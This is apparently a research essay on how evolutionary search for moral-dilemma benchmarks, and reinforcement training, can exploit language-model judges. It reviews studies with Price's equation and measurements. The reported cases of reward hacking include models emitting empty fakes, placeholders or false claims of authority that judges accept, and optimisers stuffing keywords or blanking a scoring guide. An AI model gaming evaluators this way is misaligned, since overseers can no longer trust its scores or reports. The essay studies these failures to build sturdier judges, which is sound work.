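Selection reduces variation. After one round in which all three variances start at 1, var(q) among the survivors is about 0.72. The survivors' q and b are also negatively correlated, since a scenario with little real conflict needed a lot of bias to be selected. If rewriting added no new variety, the next round's gain in q would be about 0.57 instead of 1.01. The generator normally does add variety, and the kind it adds determines whether q or b can increase more.

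The independence of q and b is doubtful from the start. If they are correlated, the formula becomes

gain in q = i·[var(q) + cov(q, b)]/sd(s),

and real conflict can fall. If the judge mistakes gravity for difficulty, for example, making the patient's death on the flight almost certain raises b but lowers q. With var(q) at 0.25, the other variances at 1 and a covariance of −0.4, q loses 0.22 per round while b gains 0.87. The average score still goes up.

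Full inheritance is a strong assumption too. Frank rearranges Price's equation so that the selection term is multiplied by the slope of offspring on parents, which measures how much of a parent's advantage survives. If a rewrite kept all of a survivor's advantage in b but only 60% of its advantage in q, the gains in the first row of the table would be 1.01 for bias and 0.61 for real conflict. A difference like this seems likely because a conflict depends on several facts that have to stay consistent, and one careless edit can open a way out, whereas a line about agony still affects the judge as long as the rewrite keeps it.

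The generator may also change texts in one direction regardless of the score, such as by adding melodrama whenever it rewrites. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems*, which applies Price's equation to knowledge that people edit together, describes a similar effect in which people change what they pass on non-randomly, according to their own perceptions. In a dilemma search, such changes by the generator would add to b even without selection.

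The formula also treats the scenarios as one population. The breeders' version strictly applies only to selection within a single population, according to *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes*, and assumes that the measure tracks true genetic value equally well throughout. A judge might score tax-advice scenarios accurately but score hospital scenarios too high. If both are in one pool, the hospital scenarios will displace the tax ones, even if the judge ranks the scenarios within each group correctly.

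For these reasons, figures from one round can't predict the results of the tenth. Frank and Gardner both stress that Price's equation is an identity and can't predict anything over many generations without extra assumptions.

### Overoptimisation in reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a fall in true quality when researchers optimise language models against a learned score. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human preferences, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices, then optimised answers against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For picking the best of n samples, the gold score followed

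R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. It peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β.

Gao and colleagues also worked out that if the proxy's noise is independent, the gains divide between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances, as in the derivation above, so the gold score can't fall. They attributed the fall they observed mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length when it no longer helps. Similarly, an extra complication might improve a fifty-word dilemma and ruin a six-hundred-word one, while the judge rewards it in both.

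*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the approach with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. Performance grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the allowed divergence. Past a certain point, optimising harder doesn't help without far more data. A judge that is only prompted to rate dilemmas has no obvious M, so a tester can't use the law to decide when to stop.

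### Sampling, rewriting and training

A score can change what a system produces when it is used to pick among samples, revise a text that the system reuses, or train a model's weights. Wahi compares these uses by the behaviour each can produce. Picking returns only texts that the generator already writes, so a hundred draws will probably miss a flaw that turns up once in ten thousand. Revising a text can shift everything written from it, and a small edit may have a large effect, though people can at least read the edit. Training can make very unlikely behaviour common, and it is hard to tell what changed by inspecting the weights.

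Picking stays closest to the generator's ordinary output, but that doesn't show that it is the safest method. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs that are all worthless, though the judge wrongly gives the second a score of 1. One method can move the probabilities to (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), a divergence of 0.280. Another can move them only to (0.33, 0.40, 0.27), a divergence of 0.013. The second method's divergence is about twenty times smaller, yet only the second method makes the overrated output more common.

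A second example with five possible texts and two judges shows how much depends on where the error lies.

| Text | Share of ordinary output | Real quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge A overrates two rare texts, 4 and 5. Without selection, average quality is 0.31. Selecting the text that judge A scores highest from eight draws raises it to 0.68, because that is usually text 3. With a hundred draws, at least one of texts 4 and 5 nearly always appears, and quality drops to 0.29. Judge B overrates the most common text, so quality falls to 0.18 with only two draws. Wahi also tried a more restricted method, meant to resemble a limited change of prompt. Its final quality was 0.60 under judge A, where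 its limits kept it from concentrating on text 5, and 0.04 under judge B.

Evolutionary search revises scenarios as well as selecting them. If it keeps the best of four rewrites of a parent scenario, the earlier bound for a single draw limits the divergence from what the generator would normally write from that parent to ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64. The bounds for successive rounds can't simply be added up, because Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Even a reliable total would not show whether the search had moved towards better conflicts or towards the judge's mistakes.

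### Which error a model exploits first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether one can predict which mistake training will exploit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

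Some judges accept empty answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers collected 14 families of these fakes. Before training, they measured how often the judge accepted each one (its false-positive rate) and how often the model wrote it (its propensity). Multiplying these two rates together, and then by the 256 answers in a training step, gives the fake's exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded fakes per step.

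Before fine-tuning, the model wrote only 19 fakes in 174,760 answers, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples in which each family of fakes made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the fake with the highest exposure took hold first. The fake that the judge accepted most readily took hold first in only 6 of those runs, and the fake that the model wrote most often did so in only 2.

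In six further runs, each seeded with only two fakes, the model wrote one fake more often, but the judge accepted the other more readily. In one run, the model wrote a false claim of authority in 2.1% of answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. The model wrote a bogus explanation in only 0.6% of answers, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. The claim of authority took hold first, and the fake with the higher exposure also took hold first in the other five runs. In three of the six runs, the fake that the judge accepted more readily later replaced the first one, so exposure predicts which fake takes hold first better than which one prevails later.

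Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight tries. On easy problems, correct answers also earn rewards, so an accepted fake scores little better than the rest of its group. An accepted fake on a hard problem counted for about 2.6 times as much as one on an easy problem. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which bias makes up more of the progress when real improvements are scarce. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, which might explain part of the gap.

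### Rising acceptance without rising accuracy

The fakes in that experiment were easy to recognise. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied judges that are given a problem and a full solution but no correct answer to compare it with. Wang trained two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems in 12 pairings with eight judges.

Averaged over repeated runs, accuracy on held-out problems rose by less than 4 percentage points in every pairing. The judge's acceptance of those answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. When the smaller model trained with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 2% and acceptance reached 100%.

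Weak models might fail to improve under any reward, so Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers instead of the judge. The larger model then gained 5.4 points, which suggests that the judge had limited its improvement. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judge alone.

The accepted errors often looked like ordinary work. In one solution, the model correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. Similarly, a dilemma could be well written and balanced but fail because its second sentence gives the assistant the patient's phone number.

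Wang also asked whether a judge fails because it is weak in itself or because it is weak relative to the model it judges. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger capability advantage over its 0.5-billion model than the 7-billion judge had over its 1.5-billion model. Even so, the 3-billion judge came to accept half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected after about 26 steps of the model's training, compared with 90 for the 7-billion judge. Across the 12 pairings, judges that initially distinguished right answers from wrong ones better ended up accepting fewer additional errors (a correlation of −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The quality of the judge therefore seems to matter more than the gap, although Wang notes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two effects formally. Size was a poor guide across model families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion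 parameters, the share of originally rejected wrong answers that the judge eventually accepted was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

### From training runs to evolutionary search

The idea behind exposure should carry over, because a search can't select a feature that the generator never writes or the judge never rewards. If a feature appears in a share p of the variants and adds a points to the score, it contributes a²p(1 − p) to var(b). Suppose a line about agony appears in 30% of variants and adds half a point, while a fake quotation from an ethicist appears in 2% and adds a full point. If var(q) and var(e) are 1 and other biases contribute 1 to var(b), keeping the top 10% raises the first feature from 30% to about 41% and the second from 2% to about 5%. The line about agony gains more percentage points at first, but the quotation more than doubles and could overtake it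 later, much as some fakes did in Lyu and colleagues' runs. A population of twenty, though, has a 67% chance of not containing the quotation.

The timing of exploitation in training doesn't predict when it will happen in an evolutionary search. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, each fake had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation took hold. A search can keep one lucky text and base every later scenario on it, so a single success may be enough. But rare flaws have far fewer chances to appear in a search, because ten rounds of forty variants produce only 400 texts, while a training run of 300 steps produces 76,800 answers.

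Another difference is that training changes the model, which then repeats the exploit on new problems, while an evolutionary search leaves the generator unchanged. A tester can therefore discard the texts and start again, although the same judge will favour the same features next time.

Wang could see accuracy stall while acceptance rose because maths problems have correct answers. A search for dilemmas measures only how often the judge accepts a scenario, unless someone separately measures whether the values in it really conflict.

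It is less clear how much a better judge would help. The models in both studies were small, and a current frontier model would probably not accept a lone curly bracket as an answer. Wang's correlation also suggests that more accurate judges limit the damage. But Lyu and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned to judge answers with the original model, and the fine-tuned judge was easier to exploit despite being more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). On hard problems, training exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Ordinary answers rarely contain such text, so testing on them couldn't reveal the weakness. A dilemma judge that agrees with people on typical scenarios could have similar gaps, and a search would produce texts that exploit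 them.

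## Recorded cases of generators satisfying a judge

In puzzle writing, contract review, research planning and safety testing, researchers have found generators exploiting a judge's errors. The published reports show what kinds of text raise a score without raising quality, and how researchers discovered the problem. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people can only publish the cases they notice.

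### Labels copied from the text

*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2024) describes ACES, a system that evolves Python puzzles. It keeps a MAP-Elites-style grid with a cell for each combination of programming skills. In each round, ACES picks a target combination, shows the generator puzzles from the three nearest filled cells, and asks for harder puzzles that need the target skills. A second language model, the labeller, decides which skills each new puzzle needs and therefore which cell it belongs in.

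In early experiments, the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles and described them as needing whatever skills the prompt had requested. The labeller labelled them to match, so a trivial puzzle could land in the cell for a rare combination of skills. ACES then used it too often as an example, and the misleading descriptions spread to later puzzles. Dharna and colleagues add that the problem was discovered in a run that started with only three puzzles. Most cells filled up, so the archive appeared to hold a wide range of sophisticated problems.

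Neither account gives the number of wrong labels. To address the wrong labels, Pourcel and colleagues had a language model describe each finished puzzle without seeing which skills the prompt had asked for, then gave that description to the labeller.

A puzzle's difficulty was harder to fake, because ACES measured it by having a model attempt the puzzle 50 times. The researchers still thought of a way to cheat, by writing a puzzle that randomly accepts any answer one time in fifty, but they never saw the generator do this. A confusing dilemma can similarly distort a score based on counting choices, because it can make the choices random.

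An archive of dilemmas sorted by value pair would have the same weakness in its labels. If the prompt asks for a conflict between loyalty and honesty, the generator can just write both words. *Right vs. Right* (2024) used two language models to build a set of 1,730 dilemmas. The model that wrote a dilemma also explained how it captured the requested values, and the researchers kept the dilemma if the format was correct and the explanation mentioned both values. An explanation can mention both values even when the story involves only one. The researchers filtered only once, so mislabelled dilemmas weren't used to generate new ones, as they could be in an evolutionary search.

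### Vocabulary that earns points

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running systems in which one language model, the optimiser, rewrites another model's instructions to raise its score. One task was to check contract clauses against company policy. Human reviewers had already decided whether each clause broke the policy, marked the offending words and written their reason. The system scored the model on all three, and a language-model judge decided whether the model's reason matched the reviewer's.

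The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser changed the instructions to make every reason begin with a stock preamble full of them. The pass rate for reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change. This would have looked like a large improvement if the system had not also scored the decisions separately.

Those percentages probably rest on very few cases. The test sets that scored reasons this way had at most 19 cases each, so 23.1% would be 3 out of 13. No number out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the two rates seem to cover different numbers of cases. Wahi gives no figures for precision. I would trust the direction of the effect more than its size. The judge came from a frontier model family released in 2026, so the weakness isn't confined to old or small models.

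### Gaps that the judge fills in

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose ideas in response to research questions taken from published papers. A judge saw the question, the proposed idea and the abstract of the real paper. It gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's method and 0 if it didn't.

The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training data, then climbed steeply and settled near 1 by the eleventh. By then the model was writing a placeholder such as "your answer here" instead of proposing an idea. The judge, which could see the abstract, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, compared that idea with the abstract and found a match. The researchers discovered this by reading samples that had received the full reward.

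They then redesigned the judge as a panel in which two model instances debate the match and a third decides. They tested it on 177 ideas labelled by seven experts. The panel accepted no bad ideas in any of five runs, while about 15% of the ideas that a single judge accepted were bad. But the panel rejected 70% of the good ideas. The published rates imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were good, so the panel accepted only about 17 per run. Even if 15% of its acceptances were wrong in the long run, it would have about a 6% chance of accepting 17 ideas without a mistake. The test also covered only the exploits that had already appeared in training.

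A dilemma judge could also add details that a scenario leaves out. Suppose a scenario says that the assistant "cannot honour both duties" but never explains why. A judge trained on thousands of dilemmas can easily supply a reason, such as a patient nobody can reach, and then score the scenario as if it included that reason, though the subject models might supply a different one.

Wahi describes a system for improving a judge of code quality in which the optimiser replaced the judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained any ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because those 3s happened to be closer to the reference scores than the original judge's ratings, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the empty guide. Only a human audit caught the mistake. A dilemma search has a similar weakness if it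 gives a default score whenever it can't read the judge's answer.

### What a second evaluator saw

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) used evolutionary search to find prompts that draw unsafe responses from a target model. One experiment compared two selection methods. The first replaced the prompt in a cell whenever Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gave the response to the new prompt a higher probability of being unsafe. The second had a language model compare the two responses, in both orders. GPT-4, which played no part in the selection, also evaluated the results.

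Selecting prompts by the classifier's score raised success as measured by Llama Guard but lowered it as measured by GPT-4. The researchers also judged the resulting prompts lower in quality. In an account that Dharna and colleagues collected, Samvelyan says the classifier had started to mark safe responses as unsafe, which filled the archive with prompts that didn't work.

An ordinary accuracy check might not have predicted this. On a separate sample of 100 prompts and responses, Llama Guard agreed with human annotators 78% of the time and GPT-4 did so 81% of the time. Both evaluators looked adequate, since the annotators agreed with one another only 83% of the time. But the sample seems to have come from searches that used direct comparison, so it would have contained few of the texts that a search on Llama Guard's score produces.

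The classifier's score also hit its ceiling. Once the probabilities were close to 1, new prompts rarely replaced old ones, while the search that used comparisons kept updating its archive. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons partly for this reason. They may be right, but the two versions also used different models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the model.

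GPT-4 also makes mistakes, but its verdict is still informative because the search never selected for those mistakes. The second evaluator would lose that advantage if a tester started using it to choose survivors.

### More decisive arguments, no better judgement

A judge can also reward a real quality that isn't what the researchers ultimately want. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model as a generator of arguments about the dilemmas that had passed their logic-solver check. For each dilemma, it wrote eight answers arguing from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders, and training reinforced the answers that won.

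The arguments became more prescriptive, using "must" and "should" much more often and words such as "because" and "though" less often. The reward favoured these words of obligation more than any other stylistic feature that changed consistently.

The researchers then tested the model on other material:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flipped when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
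| Advice that was indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Cases in which the model sided with the narrator from both sides | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Fables matched to the correct moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but its moral judgement didn't improve. The fall on fables is small, though its 95% interval (1.5 to 4.8 points) excludes zero. Two variants of the training, one using synthetic dilemmas, showed the same overall pattern. However, each version was trained only once, and no person rated the new arguments.

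This isn't clearly a case of judge exploitation. On arguments written by people, the trained judge picked the human favourite about as often as it had before training (82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4%, on pairs that both versions could decide). The generated arguments may really have improved by the judge's standards. If so, the mistake was to expect better arguments to lead to better moral judgement.

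Four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, were enough to cut order flips to 2.1%, but they also raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. Giving the same verdict in both orders is therefore only weak evidence that a dilemma judge is reliable.

### An apparent conflict at the clinic

What follows is inference from these cases, because none of them involved breeding dilemmas. After several rounds of selection, the clinic scenario might read like this:

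> The assistant agonises over an impossible choice between two sacred duties. Confidentiality commands silence, because a frightened man once begged the clinic to tell no one about his collapsed lung. Preventing harm commands speech, because his flight leaves in three hours and nobody can reach him. His daughter, who buried her mother last year, is pleading for the truth. To speak is to betray a father's trust for ever. To stay silent is to gamble with a father's life. The assistant opens the file again and finds his insurance details, a consent form he signed yesterday allowing staff to discuss his condition with his daughter, and a reminder about an unpaid bill. Whatever the assistant does, something precious will be lost.

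The consent form replaces the patient's earlier request, so confidentiality no longer gives the assistant a reason to stay silent, and the assistant should warn the daughter. In the earlier decomposition, this scenario has very little real conflict (q) and a lot of text that could earn undeserved points (b).

The search can produce this result without aiming for it. One rewrite adds the agony, another names the duties, and a third adds paperwork to make the scene more realistic. If that paperwork includes the consent form and the judge doesn't lower the score, the next generation inherits the form, even though selection favoured only the rhetoric.

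A current frontier model would probably notice the consent form in a passage this short. In a longer text, it might miss a less obvious way out of the dilemma, such as a clinic policy on page two that lets relatives receive urgent warnings. A judge can also notice a flaw and still reward it. One judge in Wahi's report gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that silently discarded every error, and approvingly described this behavior as defensive. A dilemma judge could similarly praise the consent form as a complicating factor.

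Running the subject models might not expose the problem. If some of them miss the form and keep the secret while others see it and warn the daughter, the disagreement score will be high. If a single model notices the form in half of its runs, its choices will split evenly. In both cases the scenario measures careful reading. The logic solver would also pass the scenario if the model translating the story left out the form.

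### Signs to look for

The invented passage has five features that I would expect a search to produce when the judge rewards the appearance of conflict:

- Announced conflict: the text calls the choice impossible or agonising, which costs the generator one sentence and requires no facts.
- Named values: "confidentiality" and "preventing harm" appear as words, so a judge can label the scenario without finding either value in the events.
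- Stacked stakes: the mother's death and the three-hour deadline add to the collapsed lung, although the death gives no reason for either action.
- Matched rhetoric: each duty "commands" something, and each action gets one equally grave sentence. The prose is balanced even though the options aren't.
- A buried way out: a fact that serves both values, or removes the claim of one, sits among details that look unimportant.

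Of the five signs, only the buried way out makes the conflict false. Without the consent form, the passage would describe a real conflict in overwrought prose. A plainly written scenario can also contain a way out. The other four signs are reasons to read a scenario more closely, but rejecting every text that shows them would lose some good dilemmas.

The signs may also come from the generator's instructions, before any selection. The prompt for *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, calls for "obvious value conflicts" and a detailed account of the character's internal struggles. A generator that follows it will make the conflict explicit from the start. The dilemma-writing prompt in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) instead calls for a neutral tone, several plausible options and no obviously correct answer. It also includes an instruction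 not to explain which principles conflict unless basic clarity requires it.

Neutral instructions are the better starting point because they leave fewer easily produced features for selection to amplify. Their effect probably won't last many rounds if the judge still rewards drama, since a rewrite that breaks the instructions slightly will tend to outscore one that follows them.

### The missing experiment

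As of December 2026, searches of the preprint literature have found no experiment that evolves dilemmas using a judge's scores and separately measures whether they contain a real conflict. Naphade and colleagues filtered their generated dilemmas once and did not rewrite those that passed. *Raising the Bar* and *Value Compass Benchmarks* evolve their questions, but based on how the models being tested answer them. The closest parallel is *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, in which people rated evolved stories and opinion pieces, and signs of exploitation were more frequent with some search methods than with others. It is not known whether the same would be true of dilemmas.

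*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) provides a design for such an experiment. One language model rewrites an essay over several rounds using scores and comments from another, while people score the essays independently. Neither model receives the human scores, so the rewriting can't adapt to them.

*RoleCDE* (2026), a benchmark for role-playing models, includes a usable guide for human annotators. Annotators read a scenario with a pair of values and mark the conflict as significant, moderate or absent. They consider whether the values are explicitly opposed or easy to reconcile, and whether choosing one option necessarily sacrifices the other value. They must not reinterpret the scenario, bring in their own moral preferences or think about how a language model would respond.

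A researcher could run a dilemma search for ten rounds, take a sample from each round, and give the samples to annotators in random order without the judge's scores. If the judge's scores rose while the share of scenarios that annotators marked as significant conflicts stayed flat or fell, the search would be exploiting the judge. The researcher would also need to compare this with a second search that picked its survivors at random, because the generator might add melodrama to every rewrite regardless of what the judge rewarded.

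The annotators would also need to judge whether one value plainly outweighs the other. The *RoleCDE* guide doesn't include this question, so a choice between keeping a patient's secret and saving him from almost certain death could still count as a significant conflict.

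## Building a selection rule and auditing what it produces

Until somebody runs that experiment, a tester who evolves dilemmas has to choose a selection rule without knowing how soon it will fail. The rule has to combine several scores, because each score misses faults that another can catch. Some combinations are harder to exploit than others, and researchers have measured how well several safeguards work on judges in other fields.

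### Adding, multiplying or setting minimums

In this invented example, a search has produced four scenarios, each with four scores from 0 to 1. The answer rate is the share of runs in which the subject models commit to an action.

| Scenario | Difficulty | Genuineness | Disagreement | Answer rate | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.228 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 2.95 | 0.203 |
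| C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.60 | 0.151 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 0.084 |

Adding the scores ranks B first. B could be the clinic scenario with the consent form, which sounds agonising and splits the subject models but hardly contains a conflict. Its combined lead of 0.60 over A on difficulty and disagreement outweighs its 0.50 deficit on genuineness. Multiplying the scores ranks A first, because one low factor lowers the whole product. A third rule requires at least 0.5 for genuineness and 0.8 for the answer rate, then ranks the remaining scenarios by disagreement. B fails on genuineness and C on answer rate, which leaves A ranked above D.

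The product and the minimums agree here, but the product ranks A only slightly above B. B would overtake A if its genuineness score rose from 0.30 to 0.34, and a judge's score could easily change that much if it scored the same text twice. B would need a genuineness score of 0.50 to pass the minimum.

A ranking based on the sum also depends on how widely each score varies. If the judge gives almost every scenario a difficulty between 0.8 and 0.9, difficulty will hardly affect the ranking, whatever weight the tester meant it to have.

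Minimums also change what the search selects for. Under the third rule, padding that makes the judge more confident of a conflict no longer helps a scenario once it has passed. The search then selects for disagreement, which the generator can raise with ambiguous wording, so the tester should recalculate disagreement with each model left out in turn and rank scenarios by the lowest result.

Without the minimum answer rate, C would win in this example. A refusal can be a real choice, so the tester would do better to record refusals separately and count only blank or unreadable responses against the minimum. C might then pass, but its high disagreement score would need a second look if refusals had caused it.

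A minimum score also lets some bad scenarios through by luck. If a scenario's genuineness score averages 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between readings, it will reach the 0.5 minimum on about 16% of readings. Requiring it to pass two separate readings cuts this to about 2.5%. The second reading is worth doing because every rewrite gets another chance to pass by luck.

A second reading by the same judge doesn't help if the judge is consistently wrong. Suppose new wording raises B's genuineness score to 0.7 without changing the story. B's sum is now 3.35 and its product 0.474, both the highest of the four. It also passes both minimums and has more disagreement than A or D, so it wins under all three rules. No formula can correct a component score that the wording has inflated, so the tester has to protect the component score itself.

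### Comparing scenarios in both orders

Replacing ratings with comparisons is one way to protect a judged score, because comparisons can't hit a ceiling as the classifier's scores did in Rainbow Teaming. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a thesis that includes that work, adds that language models agree with people more often when they compare two responses than when they grade one. Samvelyan's judge compared each pair several times with the positions swapped, and the majority verdict determined which prompt was kept. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) offers a related explanation, that a direct rating relies on a poorly calibrated internal scale, while in a comparison each response is a reference point for the other.

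Each comparison needs to be run in both orders, even with a good judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. Reversing the order changed 32.0% of verdicts from the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 14.7% from the much more accurate MiniMax-M2.7. A cautious rule is to replace an old scenario only if the new one wins in both orders, and to count any other result as a draw.

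Running both orders doesn't stop a judge from favouring a style of writing, and comparisons may make that problem worse. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had a model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. About 35% of preferences flipped when the judge compared the answers directly, even with both orders combined, compared with 9% when it rated each answer separately.

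In another test, the researchers compared answers that followed their instructions equally well. Ratings tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but direct comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%. A judge that has to choose between two equally good texts may well choose by tone, which is often the main difference between two variants of the same dilemma.

The 9% may make ratings look better than they are, since a score that rarely changes for bad reasons may also fail to change when it should. The four judges were also open models that newer ones have surpassed. Even so, these results conflict with Samvelyan's advice. A search with minimums can use both methods, with separate ratings deciding whether a scenario passes and comparisons ranking only those that do. The question for the comparison should be narrow, such as "In which scenario are the two options more evenly balanced?"

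Both methods are subject to order effects. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges tend to pick scores at particular positions in the list of options. The order of the criteria also affects the scores when one prompt asks about several. Shuffling the options a few times and averaging the results reduced the error for most models. Comparisons can also be circular, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner depends on which pairs the tester ran.

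### Asking for reasons first

When a judge writes its score before its explanation, the explanation tends to justify the score already given. Wahi tested this effect on a judge that rated the quality of 54 code directories. When the output format put the reasons first and the scoring guide stayed the same, exact agreement with the reference labels rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points on a five-point scale.

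The gain is smaller than it looks, at 28 exact matches instead of 23, and the original prompt had already reached 25 before several rounds of rewording. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 reference examples, and a model calibrated against those scores labeled the other 39. Each figure comes from a single run.

The four rounds before that may be more useful to a tester. In them, Wahi tightened the definitions, capped the scores for known kinds of defect and added step-by-step verification, but none of these changes raised exact agreement above its starting level. Similarly, a judge that rates a dilemma as balanced because its stakes are grave may keep doing so after the tester adds a paragraph telling it not to.

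Other studies suggest that the value of reasoning depends on the task. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports clear gains in accuracy and robustness for Qwen 3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, removing the explanation generally made judges worse on the easier set of questions. On the harder set, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. A possible explanation, from *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), is that reasoning helps when a judge has to verify something and can hurt when it leads the judge to consider irrelevant factors.

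Judging a dilemma involves both kinds of work. Looking for an action that serves both values is verification, so giving reasons should help. Weighing the two sides leaves more room for invention, and a judge giving reasons might make up a family history that isn't in the clinic scenario. The tester can limit this by requiring the judge to quote the scenario for every reason, then having a program check that the quoted words appear in the text.

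### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges from other companies seems an obvious remedy, since a text that exploits one model's weakness might not exploit another's. How much it helps depends on whether the judges' errors are independent. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ for nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to about 2.6.

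The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. Even on the 319 pairs where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using other established ways of combining them, recovered at most 11% of what the panel had lost through shared errors.

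Using stronger judges doesn't prevent shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known preferences. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors were about as correlated between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as they were among Gemini models (0.40).

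Frontier models and small open models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Combining six frontier models with five small open ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But weaker judges can make the majority verdict less accurate even when they add independent evidence. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three judges from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. On a second dataset, where the frontier judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better than those three, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

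Asking one judge repeatedly is even worse. Yang and colleagues took five votes from Qwen3-1.7B on each LLMBar question, which raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared panels with the best single judge on seven sets of graded answers and found no set where the panel's median score was clearly more accurate. On 83 cases that a decision model called Jev got confidently wrong, the median of three language-model judges was the same wrong answer 82 times.

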